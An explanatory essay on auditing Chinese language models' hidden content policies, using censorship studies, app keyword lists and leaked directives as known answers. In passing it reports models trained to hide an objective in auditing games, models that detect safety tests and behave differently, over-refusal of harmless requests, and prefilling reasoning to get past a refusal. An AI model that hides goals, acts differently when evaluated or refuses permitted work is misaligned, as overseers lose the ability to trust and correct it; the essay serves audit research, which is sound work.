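# Using Documented Chinese Censorship Rules to Test Audits of Language Models

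## Why audits of hidden content policies need known answers

A language model's content policy is the set of subjects and requests that it refuses, deflects, slants or answers falsely. Developers set much of this policy during training and rarely publish it, so outsiders have to audit the model to learn it. Chinese models are the best-known case. In the post *Test your interpretability techniques by de-censoring Chinese models*, a researcher asks Qwen3 VL 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, how many people died in the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The model warns of "false and potentially illegal information" and gives no number. When asked about the photograph of "Tank Man", the protester who blocked a column of tanks the day after the killings, it says the picture is a fabrication.

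In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions about Tiananmen and eleven other sensitive subjects to Qwen3-32B, ten times each. They had picked questions that the model answered badly. About 37% of its answers contradicted at least one established fact and another 6% were refusals, but some were correct and detailed. A model is unlikely to guess such details correctly, so it must have the information, and something in its training keeps it from giving that information reliably.

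CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Qwen still did not acknowledge the crackdown. This behaviour reaches far beyond China. Alibaba's open models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), and other developers have built more than 300,000 derivatives from them.

### How a model comes to refuse

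A developer builds a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each error, and the weights gradually store a great deal of information about the world. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights with a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes post-training for Tulu 3, an openly documented model. Tulu 3 first imitates sample answers, then learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally practises tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

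Refusals come mostly from post-training. If the developer's examples pair questions about 1989 with apologies, the model learns to apologise, but it often retains the information from pretraining. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, showed this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked directly about the Tiananmen protests, R1 replied that it was unsure how to approach the subject and offered to chat about mathematics and coding. Rager and Bau then wrote the words "I know this" at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. This time R1 described the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the army's use of force. This is an example of elicitation, which means changing the prompt, the sampling or the weights so that a model states what it normally withholds.

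The experiment was possible because DeepSeek had released R1's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model outside the developer's service, and any restrictions that remain are its trained-in policy. A commercial chatbot may also have a service filter, which is separate software that blocks questions, search results or answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter affects only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model.

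A behavioural audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Rager and Bau's experiment was behavioural, even though they supplied part of the reasoning themselves. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights or its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. For example, Casademunt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations to separate a model's false statements from its true ones.

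### The evaluation problem

Either kind of audit ends in a claim that a model restricts certain subjects. That claim is hard to check because the content policy is hidden, which is also why someone wanted the audit. Suppose an audit returns twenty topics. Its precision is the share of those twenty that the model really restricts, and an auditor can estimate it by asking the model about each one. Its recall is the share of all restricted topics that are among the twenty, and computing it requires a complete list of the restricted topics.

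Precision also gets harder when a model gives false answers instead of refusing. The post on de-censoring Chinese models also describes a researcher who knew nothing about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and tried to learn about it only by questioning Qwen3 30B. He concluded that it was a small organisation that had caused riots, and that the authorities had responded with ordinary prosecutions for fraud and incitement. In fact, the movement had tens of millions of practitioners at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass detention and torture. He could not have known from the conversation alone that his audit had failed.

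A fixed list of test questions can miss censorship because it covers only what its author thought to ask. Perplexity modified a version of R1 to remove its censorship, tested the result on a fixed benchmark and found no censorship. Rager and colleagues searched the same model without a list and found that its compressed version, which takes less memory to run, still refused some requests in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

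So people who develop audit methods look for models whose hidden policies are already known, and they usually get these models in one of three ways.

Researchers can test audits by planting a hidden behaviour in a model themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an auditing game in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it, and four other teams tried to find the objective. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026), and the one that failed had no access to the training data. Researchers who plant a behaviour know exactly what an audit should find, although Casademunt and colleagues warn that an implanted behaviour may be unusually narrow and easy to detect.

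Auditors can also use a model with published training data. The examples that taught Tulu 3 to refuse are public and cover 36 topics, from harmful language to questions that treat the model as a person, so Rager and colleagues could count how many of those topics their search found. Few developers publish this much. Even when they do, the answer key only lists what the model was trained to refuse. The model may not have learned to refuse every topic on the list, and it may also refuse topics that aren't on it.

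They can instead pick models whose developers must follow rules that outsiders have recorded. China is an unusually good source of such models. Scholars have tracked deleted posts, extracted keyword lists from apps and collected leaked directives, and the government publishes its regulations. A restriction that appears in any of these records is a documented rule. Because no experimenter designed the resulting behaviour, the test is closer to what auditors of commercial models face, but the answer key is much less exact.

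### From the state's rule to the model's answer

A company interprets a rule from Beijing and then trains its model. The rule, the interpretation, the training and the observed answer can all differ, and the question about the Tiananmen death toll shows how.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI, as quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The quoted wording names no events and leaves open whether a casualty estimate, for example, harms the nation's image.

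The company has to decide whether the model should refuse, recite the official account, or report foreign estimates and attribute them. Outsiders seldom see that decision. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to describe "specific guidelines" under which an answer about China's reputation should be positive. This is weak evidence about what Alibaba wrote down, because a model's account of its own instructions may be made up. It is clearer that companies under the same rules produce models that behave differently. On Pan and Xu's 145 political questions in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32% of the time and BaiChuan 60%. More recently, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and its answer began with "Yes".

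If the company settles on refusal, the model has to generalize from its training examples to phrasings they do not contain, and it does so unevenly. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares how strongly a model with 8 billion parameters favours true statements over false alternatives. The model favoured the true statement that the government had sent the military against civilian protesters in 1989, with a margin of +17.96. But it favoured a false alternative to the statement that the authorities censor discussion of the massacre, with a margin of −17.56. Restrictions can also weaken when one model learns from another. Casademunt and colleagues tried a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, but dropped it from their study because it produced falsehoods far less often than R1.

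Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) consider this sort of training too unreliable to meet China's legal standards alone, which would explain why companies add filters. With a filter in place, the user may see something other than what the model wrote. Asianet Newsable reports that when The Register asked Alibaba's Qwen chatbot to describe the events in Tiananmen Square on June 3, 1989, it got a content-security error. That error doesn't show what the model would have answered. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test in which nine models were asked about feminism in China, and text twice appeared on the screen and then vanished. Running the weights directly removes the filter, but other distortions can remain. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise when someone is evaluating them, according to research covered in Constantin's *Chinese AI models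 are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

Scoring an audit against documented rules is complicated because the audit is meant to find the policy in the model's weights, and a rule affects the weights only after the company interprets it and trains the model to follow it. If a model freely answers a question that the record marks as restricted, the record may be out of date, the company may have interpreted the rule leniently, the training may not have worked, or the auditor may have seen one of the model's occasional correct answers.

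### Why companies are likely to restrict too much

The Chinese government leaves most censorship to companies. Pan and Xu explain that companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. The same arrangement covers AI services. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release, and the regulator keeps checking afterwards. After a campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator reported that companies had tightened their filtering of politically sensitive content.

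In this system, a company risks punishment if its model gives a forbidden answer, but at worst an annoyed customer if it refuses a harmless question. Liu and colleagues apply an argument that legal scholars call collateral censorship, which holds that an intermediary in this position will remove too much as a precaution. The state has reasons to be more selective. Public complaints inform it about failed policies and corrupt officials, and studies of deleted posts have found that censors target messages that could help people organise more than messages that merely criticise. A developer gets no benefit from tolerating criticism and still carries the risk, so refusing a whole topic may be easier than working out which answers are allowed. But a chatbot that refuses too often also loses users, so the extent of over-refusal has to be measured.

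Companies must also adapt the old platform rules to language models. A platform decides whether an existing post may circulate, whereas a model's restrictions apply to requests, however they are phrased, and cover tasks such as drafting and translating that platform moderation never touched. Liu and colleagues note that these restrictions are also harder to observe, because researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal. An audit is therefore not wrong to report that a model refuses something the record marks as unrestricted, since the developer may have restricted more than the state did.

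### Knowing the policy and knowing the facts

"Ground truth" has two meanings in this research. Policy ground truth is independent knowledge of what a model restricts. Factual ground truth is a set of established facts used to score the model's answers.

In most existing tests, the known answers are facts. Casademunt and colleagues collected more than 1,500 facts by asking GPT-4.1-mini, a model without these restrictions, each question 20 times. They kept claims that recurred in at least three answers and had another model check them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a judge model to label answers on censored topics as truthful, deceptive or refusing. Methods like these can show that an answer is false, but not that a developer trained the model to give it. Pan and Xu observe that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from, so a model may answer wrongly because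 it never learned the facts. Censored training text can also slant a model's answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, neither of which comes from a developer in China, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between Chinese and other models on less sensitive topics, which points towards deliberate restriction, but they do not claim that regulation caused the differences.

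Factual tests are also a poor measure of how much a policy covers. Casademunt and colleagues chose their 90 questions because Qwen3-32B answered them badly, so its failure rate on them is weak evidence of how it treats sensitive subjects in general.

An auditor who has only a list of restricted topics can miss answers that leave out important facts. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reproduces a model's answer about the highlights of Tiananmen Square in 1989. The answer describes more than 5,000 lanterns, street parades and 50 types of dumplings at the New Year festivities, but leaves out the protests. An auditor who knew only that the topic was restricted, and who looked for refusals, would have counted this as a normal reply.

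China's censorship record can supply the policy ground truth that most of these tests lack, provided that researchers can establish whether Chinese models follow the documented rules and whether audits recover the rules that the models follow. They need to answer the first question before the second, because an audit that misses a documented topic has failed only if the model restricts that topic.

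## What deleted posts show: collective action versus criticism

The idea that Chinese censors tolerate criticism but suppress organising comes mainly from three political scientists, King, Pan and Roberts (2013), who copied blog posts before the censors reached them. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* compared two theories. Under the state critique theory, censors remove posts that find fault with the government, its policies or its leaders. Under the collective-action potential theory, they remove posts about events that could bring people together outside the state's control, whether the posts praise the government or attack it. An auditor might label some questions for a model in opposite ways under the two theories, so it matters which theory fits the deletions.

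### Copying posts before deletion

China censors online speech in at least three ways. The Great Firewall blocks entire foreign websites, keyword filters stop users from posting certain words, and human censors read published posts and delete those they object to. King and colleagues studied these deletions, which are slow enough to observe because people do most of them by hand.

Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 and repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. Deletions were easy to tell apart from technical faults because a removed page often carried a notice that its content had been deleted or was under investigation, sometimes with pictures of Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's cartoon mascots. When the team monitored posts about three news stories almost continuously, most deletions came within 24 hours of posting.

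The team chose 85 topics and rated in advance how sensitive each would be. It rated the dissident artist Ai Weiwei high, the one-child policy medium and a popular online game low. The searches returned 3,674,698 posts, and the team analyzed a random sample of 127,283. The ratings were a poor guide to deletion, since censors removed 24% of posts on the high-sensitivity topics, 17% on the medium ones and 16% on the low ones. Labeling test questions by topic alone could therefore be unreliable.

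What happened around a topic mattered much more. People discuss most subjects at a steady, low level until an event sets off a burst of posts. King and colleagues looked for days on which the number of posts about a topic was roughly three standard deviations above the rest of the six months. They found 87 bursts in 67 of the topics, identified the event behind each one, and sorted the events into five categories: collective-action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. Two people familiar with Chinese politics repeated the sorting independently and agreed on 86 of the 87. They differed over an incident that was both a small protest and a criticism of censorship, in which people threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall.

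The definition of collective-action potential is more specific than the name suggests. King and colleagues define collective action as the pursuit of goals by more than one person, where someone other than the government or its agents controls or prompts it. An event has collective-action potential if it meets any of three conditions:

- it involves a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet;
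- it relates to people who have organised or incited collective action on the ground before;
- it relates to nationalist feeling of a kind that has led to protest or collective action before.

The definition depends on the event a post discusses, so the post does not have to call for action. A neutral report of a riot counts, as does a post condemning the rioters. King and colleagues suggest that censors work this way because they can easily tell whether a post is about a riot but would find it very hard to predict whether it will move anyone to join one.

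### What the censors removed

King and colleagues compared events by "censorship magnitude", the percentage of posts deleted during a burst minus the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. It averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for government policy and −4 for other news. Outside bursts, censors typically removed only 3–5% of posts, but they deleted pornography and criticism of the censors at high rates throughout the six months.

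The most heavily censored events included protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck driver killed a herder, riots by migrant workers in Zengcheng, and Ai Weiwei's arrest. But some had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, shoppers in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that the iodine in it would protect them from radiation. Censors deleted many posts about this, especially on local websites. On a local site in Wenzhou, they also removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist, even though the central government backed him. Chen had founded an environmental group with more than 400 registered members.

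Comparing supportive with critical posts took an extra step. The team's text-analysis method estimates what share of a large collection of posts falls into each category, without trying to classify every post correctly. Applied separately to the deleted and the surviving posts, it gives the share of each collection that is critical. The quantity of interest is the reverse, the share of critical posts that censors deleted, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

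P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) / P(critical)

Suppose censors delete 40 of 100 posts, and half of the deleted posts and half of the surviving ones are critical, while the rest are supportive. Censors would then have deleted 20 of the 50 critical posts and 20 of the 50 supportive ones, or 40% of each, so criticism would have made no difference to whether a post was deleted.

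King and colleagues examined three events with collective-action potential: Ai Weiwei's arrest, the Inner Mongolia protests, and a bombing in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. Censors deleted about 80% of the posts about these events, whether the posts supported the state or criticised it. They deleted about 10% of both supportive and critical posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. A random sample of posts from all the bursts of posting showed the same pattern.

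Censors left some very harsh posts online. One blogger described the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, as shameless, greedy and without humanity. Another wrote that the Communist Party had promised democracy decades ago and never delivered it, and that plans for political reform had been shelved after Tiananmen. But censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to protect people whose homes were demolished.

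This method cannot detect posts that filters stopped before publication, or posts that people were afraid to write. It also left out microblogs, which are short-message services like Twitter. And the first half of 2011 was unusually tense. After calls for a "Jasmine Revolution" inspired by the uprising in Tunisia, social media sites blocked the words "Egypt" and "Tunisia", and police in Beijing banned jasmine at flower markets, according to China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026). Censors may have worried more about crowds that spring than usual.

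### The 2014 experiment

The filters were the most serious gap, because if a site held back critical posts before publication, its human censors would look tolerant. King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote their own posts for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014) and followed them from submission. They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites, including the three leading microblogs, and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013.

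Each round paired current events that had collective-action potential with widely discussed government actions that did not. The four collective-action events were the self-immolation of a Tibetan woman whose funeral drew protesters, a village protest over land in Panxu, a deadly clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang, and an album that Ai Weiwei released about his imprisonment. For every event, native speakers wrote posts supporting and opposing the government, modelled on real ones. The same people wrote the posts for every condition and used the same keywords, so that style and vocabulary could not explain differences in censorship. Each account was randomly assigned either to support the government on a collective-action event and criticise it on one of the other events, or to do the reverse.

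Writing about a collective-action event raised the probability of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government had almost no effect. In separate estimates of that effect for twelve events and policies, all but one of the confidence intervals included zero.

King and colleagues also built their own social media site, open only to the team, to see censorship from the censor's side. They bought a web address, rented server space in China and installed a popular forum program. The program did not filter anything by default, but it let the site's owner hold posts for review by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The software company's support staff readily explained how to meet the government's requirements, and advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. King and colleagues used that ratio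 to estimate that Chinese firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors in total.

The experiment showed that automated review was common but crude. Of the 100 sites, 66 held back at least some posts before publication. Review caught 40% of all the posts the team submitted, and 63% of those never appeared. But it was barely better than chance at picking out posts about collective action. It also caught slightly more posts that favoured the government, partly because writers who praised the anti-corruption campaign used the word "corruption" more often than its critics did. Other words that seemed to trigger review included "masses", "government" and "Xinjiang". Government-run sites used review the most, apparently because their employees could lose their jobs over a single missed post. Review explained almost none of the difference between collective-action posts and the others, so hidden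 filtering did not produce the 2013 finding.

King and colleagues then tested the limits of the theory. Censors were no more likely to delete posts about an online-only protest against a school principal, or about the annual July march in Hong Kong, than posts on ordinary policy. The team also collected 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed-bun restaurant in December 2013, which many people used to complain about corruption or the lack of elections. Censors deleted 18% of the posts critical of Xi and 14% of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. They deleted only 6% of a burst of posts about Ai Weiwei and other artists with their cats, although posts about his arrest had been among the most censored of 2011.

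This evidence does not establish that anyone in Beijing wrote the rule down. King and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether a person or committee devised it or whether it emerged from the work of many censors. The rule is documented only in the sense that the deletions follow it.

### Objections to the finding

Several critics accept the deletion data but object to treating criticism as a single category. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official campaigns inviting public comment on policy proposals. Censors have an obvious reason to leave up criticism that the state has requested, so their tolerance of it may be weak evidence of how they treat unsolicited criticism. After reanalysing the aggregate data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky conclude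 that a more conservative version of the thesis is justified. The posts attacking Xi over his lunch of steamed buns partly answer the objection, since no consultation had invited them, but they concern only one event.

*The Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) separates criticism of the government's performance, such as its handling of pollution or accidents, from political challenges to the Party's right to rule. In a 2015 survey experiment, Chinese journalists and editors rated the sensitivity of 22 invented news stories on a seven-point scale. Shao changed one or two details at a time, such as whether a corrupt official was a central government minister or the head of a provincial department. In the main analysis of 59 respondents, collective-action potential raised the rating by 1.50 points and a strong political challenge raised it by 1.26. Poor performance had no effect by itself, but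 it made a strong political challenge more sensitive.

The averages fit the original theory less well. Stories with a strong political challenge and little collective-action potential averaged 4.36, compared with 3.54 for stories with the opposite combination. If deletions follow the same order, criticism of one-party rule is restricted even when nobody is organising.

Shao also objects that three of the four collective-action events in the 2014 experiment challenged the Party's authority. The fourth, a land dispute in Panxu, was mainly about local officials. Yet posts about Panxu also disappeared more often than posts about policy, so the challenge to the Party cannot explain the whole effect. Shao's own evidence is indirect. The respondents were volunteers, most of them from outlets that the Party does not directly control, and they were estimating how censors would treat news stories,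 which may face stricter rules than blog posts. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 leaked directives to the news media and found that over time the authorities banned fewer reports and more often told editors how to cover a story. A language model with an equivalent policy would give slanted answers where an auditor might expect refusals.

The posts that survive pose another challenge. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, searched 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, then the leading microblog. They found more than 2.5 million posts about protests and 382,000 about riots and other violent conflicts, and they present these as evidence against the claim that censors remove posts on such events. The counts rule out anything close to complete removal, but they do not give a deletion rate, and the collection includes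 some posts that censors deleted after the data company had copied them. Millions of protest posts could survive even if their deletion rate were 20 to 40 percentage points higher than that of policy posts.

A harder problem for the theory's logic is that Qin and colleagues could predict protests and strikes from Weibo posts a day in advance. King and colleagues argue that the state tolerates criticism partly because it reveals which local officials are failing. A government that values such information would also have some reason to leave up posts useful for predicting protests and strikes.

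Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, questions whether deletions reveal the government's intentions. Using leaked documents from Sina Weibo, Miller found that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives, largely because it did not want to censor more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Commercial interests may therefore explain some of the apparent tolerance. This weakens the theory as an account of what the state wants, but it matters less for predicting how models behave, because the companies that train them also risk losing users.

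A later study, *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021), used leaked records to examine which users and posts a social media company reported to the government. It found that the content of a post mattered less than commonly thought, and that the authorities concentrated on influential people outside the Party. This limits how far the theory extends, because reporting a user is a different kind of control from deleting a post. The focus on influential people also has no clear counterpart in a model's weights, since a model usually has no information about how many followers the person asking has.

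The evidence is thinner for later years. King and colleagues collected their deletion data between 2011 and the first year or so of Xi's presidency, and Shao's 2015 survey measures opinions about censorship rather than deletions. *Selective Control* (2022), a study of censorship in democracies and non-democracies, finds that outlets and journalists who cover collective action or have large audiences run a higher risk of severe censorship. This gives some support outside China for the idea that censors are concerned about mobilisation, but it does not show that Chinese censors still tolerate criticism as they did in 2011.

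### The prediction for a test

There are four kinds of test item, based on whether a message has collective-action potential and whether it supports or opposes the government (its valence). The percentages are the approximate deletion rates that King and colleagues reported in 2013 for their three protest-related events and three policy topics.

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
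|---|---|---|
| **Collective-action potential** | Restricted (80%) | Restricted (80%) |
| **No collective-action potential** | Unrestricted (10%) | Unrestricted (10%) |

Under the state critique theory, censors would instead restrict only the posts in the right-hand column. The two theories therefore differ only on criticism without mobilisation and mobilisation in support of the government.

Asking a language model to criticise the government is a weaker test than asking it to mobilise people in the government's support. If a model refuses to criticise a tax policy, its developer may be following a rule against criticism, or may be applying a narrower rule against mobilisation too cautiously. But a user might instead ask for a leaflet inviting neighbours to an unofficial march in support of the anti-corruption campaign. A developer worried only about criticism has no reason to restrict this.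 If the model refuses but will write an essay praising the same campaign, the request to organise probably caused the refusal.

This cell also has the least direct evidence. The supportive posts in both studies mostly took the government's side in a protest against it, as the post condemning the Fuzhou bomber did, which is different from calling supporters into the streets. King and colleagues say that censors also remove posts about rallies in favour of a popular leader or policy, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports King's example of citizens planning a party to thank city officials. But none of the four events in the 2014 experiment was such a rally. The posts supporting Chen Fei come closer, since he had the central government's approval and a record of organising.

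Who organises the event also matters. Qin and colleagues treat anti-Japanese demonstrations as the least sensitive type of collective action because the government supports them. This is consistent with the theory, which covers only action that someone outside the government controls or prompts. A request for a patriotic march is therefore a fair test item only if the organisers are acting independently of the government.

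### Why a model may follow a different rule

A rule that accurately describes which posts censors delete may not predict which requests a model refuses. The collective action theory concerns public posts, which show people that many others are angry about the same event. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so refusing to discuss a riot does not stop people from gathering. The theory gives a stronger reason to refuse when a user asks for something to distribute, such as a slogan or a plan for a march. For models, the type of request may therefore matter more than the event it mentions.

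Platform censorship also changes much faster than a model can. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes leaked Weibo logs in which each document held the orders for a single shift of 10 or 14 hours. King and colleagues found that deletions of posts about Ai Weiwei had risen to more than twice the expected rate by the day of his surprise arrest in 2011, and that deletions about the South China Sea fell before China and Vietnam announced an agreement. A model's weights stay the same until the developer trains them again, so they cannot encode a decision about this afternoon's protest. The developer has to train the model on lasting subjects or on general types of request. The model might then restrict Ai Weiwei's name all year, even in questions about his cats.

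Developers also have less reason than the state to tolerate criticism, since it brings them risk and no useful information. The 2023 measures ban content that harms the nation's image, whether or not it could help anyone organise collective action.

In 2011 censors left online the blog post complaining that political reform had stopped after the Tiananmen crackdown, yet DeepSeek R1 would not discuss the protests when asked directly. An auditor applying the theory would label a question about 1989 and political reform as unrestricted, because it involves no current protest, and would then count R1's refusal as over-caution. But R1's developer may well have meant to restrict the subject.

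## Keyword lists, leaked directives and rules for AI services

Researchers who study deletions have to infer the rules from what censors did, but other rules are available in writing. These include lists of forbidden words in apps, officials' orders to editors, and government regulations and standards for AI services, but the most specific instructions usually concern something other than a language model. One keyword list from an old chat program includes the street corner where a protest was due to take place, while the current standard for AI services sets a refusal rate but doesn't mention any specific event or person.

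### Lists extracted from apps

Many Chinese apps check messages against a list of forbidden words. If the app keeps the list on the user's device, researchers can extract all of it. If the company keeps the list on a server, researchers can only send test messages and see which ones arrive.

A detailed early record comes from TOM-Skype, the version of Skype for the Chinese market until 2013, and Sina UC, another chat program. Both downloaded encrypted keyword lists. *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* describes how Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues broke the encryption. They read Sina UC's key by pausing the program as it loaded the key. They made older versions of TOM-Skype fetch the list from their own server. They already knew that TOM-Skype blocked the word "fuck", so they deleted half of the list at a time until they found the line containing that word, then altered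 the line until they understood the encryption. They downloaded the lists daily from 2011 until the end of January 2013 and collected 4,256 different keywords.

Each entry on these lists is a string of characters for the program to match. Some are precise, such as the address of a planned "Jasmine" rally in 2011. Others catch attempts to get around the filter. Chinese speakers call the Tiananmen killings "six-four", after June 4, so the lists included "32x2" and "May 35th".

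A keyword list does not show why the company chose each entry, and an entry's meaning depends on what the program does after finding a match. TOM-Skype used some of its lists only to report messages to the company, and these contained terms as common as "Internet" and "Chinese person". One Sina UC list applied only to usernames and included "system" and "chat", possibly to stop users from posing as administrators. An auditor who merged all of these lists would wrongly conclude that China restricts discussion of the internet.

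Some entries never had any effect. In September 2012, TOM-Skype's operators added keywords about an island dispute with Japan, but encrypted them with an outdated method that the program could not read. They tried again the next day and made the same mistake. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues extracted lists from four social video platforms in 2015 and found that one of them, Sina Show, used only 108 of the 1,224 keywords built into its main program. Three of the platforms also blocked references to their competitors, a commercial rule unrelated to the state.

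A large part of the lists is not political. In the TOM-Skype and Sina UC data, the two biggest categories were illegal goods and services (677 keywords) and sexual content (663), which together make up almost a third of the total. These keywords are of little use for testing whether an audit can detect Chinese censorship, because American models also refuse many requests about weapons, drugs and pornography.

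### Lists inferred from test messages

WeChat, China's dominant chat app, censors messages on its servers. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab registered accounts in China, Canada and the United States and sent messages between them. They tested 26,821 keywords they had extracted from other apps, starting with a few hundred in a single message. If the message did not arrive, they sent half of the words, then half of those, until they found what had triggered the block. They had to compare the sender's screen with the recipient's because WeChat no longer notified either user when it blocked a message.

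In June 2016, WeChat blocked only the name Falun Gong in one-to-one chats, in both simplified and traditional characters. By August it had stopped blocking it. WeChat blocked more in group chats, which could have up to 500 members. The group-chat results may therefore be a poor guide to what a chatbot should refuse in private.

Many of the group-chat rules targeted combinations of terms. WeChat blocked messages that contained "six-four", "student" and "democracy movement" anywhere in the text, but any one of these terms alone got through. This rule blocked a message whose writer mentioned having a birthday on June 4, being a student and reading a book about democracy movements. Quartz reports that users could also send "China human rights" or "criticize Chinese government", but not both in one message. Another rule required an exact phrase, so WeChat blocked "June 4 Memorial" but delivered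 a sentence that mentioned June 4 and a memorial separately.

A keyword combination therefore describes a topic poorly. The rule about students and democracy failed to match many messages about Tiananmen but matched one about a birthday. An auditor who split the rule into separate keywords would wrongly label "student" as a restricted subject.

WeChat's rules also blocked neutral statements. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Censorship* reports more than 500 blocked keyword combinations related to COVID-19 in 2020. According to South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*, these included plain references to government policy and to Li Wenliang, a doctor who died after raising concerns about the outbreak. So a keyword rule may show that a subject worried the company, but not which opinions about it the company wanted to suppress.

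The main weakness of test messages is that they reveal only the forbidden words that researchers thought to send. A more recent and much broader study, Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), found over 60,000 rules that partly or completely censored search results on eight platforms, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. But it concerns search engines, which can hide some results about a subject and show others.

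### How far the lists agree

Most of the evidence suggests that the state did not give every company the same list, so an auditor probably can't treat one company's list as the policy for all of them. Only 138 of the 4,256 keywords from TOM-Skype and Sina UC (3.2%) appeared on both programs' lists. This small overlap also makes the WeChat test less reassuring, because a sample of words from other companies' lists could miss most of what WeChat blocked.

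In their study of video platforms, Knockel and colleagues compared lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Researchers collected 17,547 keywords from four platforms, compared the lists with each other and with older lists from chat programs, and found very little similarity between companies.

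This measure can be low even when one list was copied into another, if one is much longer than the other. For example, if all 58 keywords on a short list also appear on a list of 910, the Jaccard similarity is only about 6%. Knockel and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of each list appeared on the other and took the larger figure. This showed that the platform GuaGua was using a near-exact copy, with one keyword added, of a list from around 2004 that Sina UC had also used. GuaGua's founders had previously worked on Sina's chat software.

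The largest comparison covers mobile games, whose publishers must submit their keyword lists to regulators. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017), in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, analysed more than 180,000 keywords from over 200 games. Of the explanations they tested, only having the same publisher and developer consistently predicted that two games would have similar lists. They conclude that no central or provincial authority controls how companies write the lists.

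The state may still supply a small number of the entries and leave companies to add the rest. Citizen Lab's *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示* (2013), whose title is a notice that some search results are missing for legal reasons, points out that a few very specific keywords appear on the lists of several services. Two companies are unlikely to come up with the same obscure phrase independently.

The low figures also exaggerate how much companies disagree about subjects. If one company blocks "32x2" and another blocks "May 35th", their lists share no keywords, but both restrict Tiananmen. Sina UC had 190 keywords about the massacre. On YY, the largest of the video platforms, the massacre accounted for more than 90% of the 2,535 keywords about events. For an audit of a language model, the subject matters more than the exact keyword, and a subject that several companies have independently listed is a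 safer choice than one listed by only one company, though GuaGua's list should not count as independent evidence.

### Leaked directives

A directive is an order from the authorities to a news outlet or an internet company. Crandall and colleagues explain that after a local propaganda office or the police tell a news site to remove an article, the site's own censors may update their filter to catch similar content.

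Outsiders know about these orders because people leak them. The best-known collection belongs to China Digital Times, a news site founded by Xiao Qiang of the University of California, Berkeley. It publishes the text of leaked orders, often only a sentence or two long, under the heading "Directives from the Ministry of Truth". It also republishes whole articles that have disappeared from Chinese websites.

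China Digital Times warns that officials sometimes give orders orally, so the published wording may be a journalist's recollection. An order may also apply to only one region or industry, and its listed date may be the day it leaked rather than the day it was issued.

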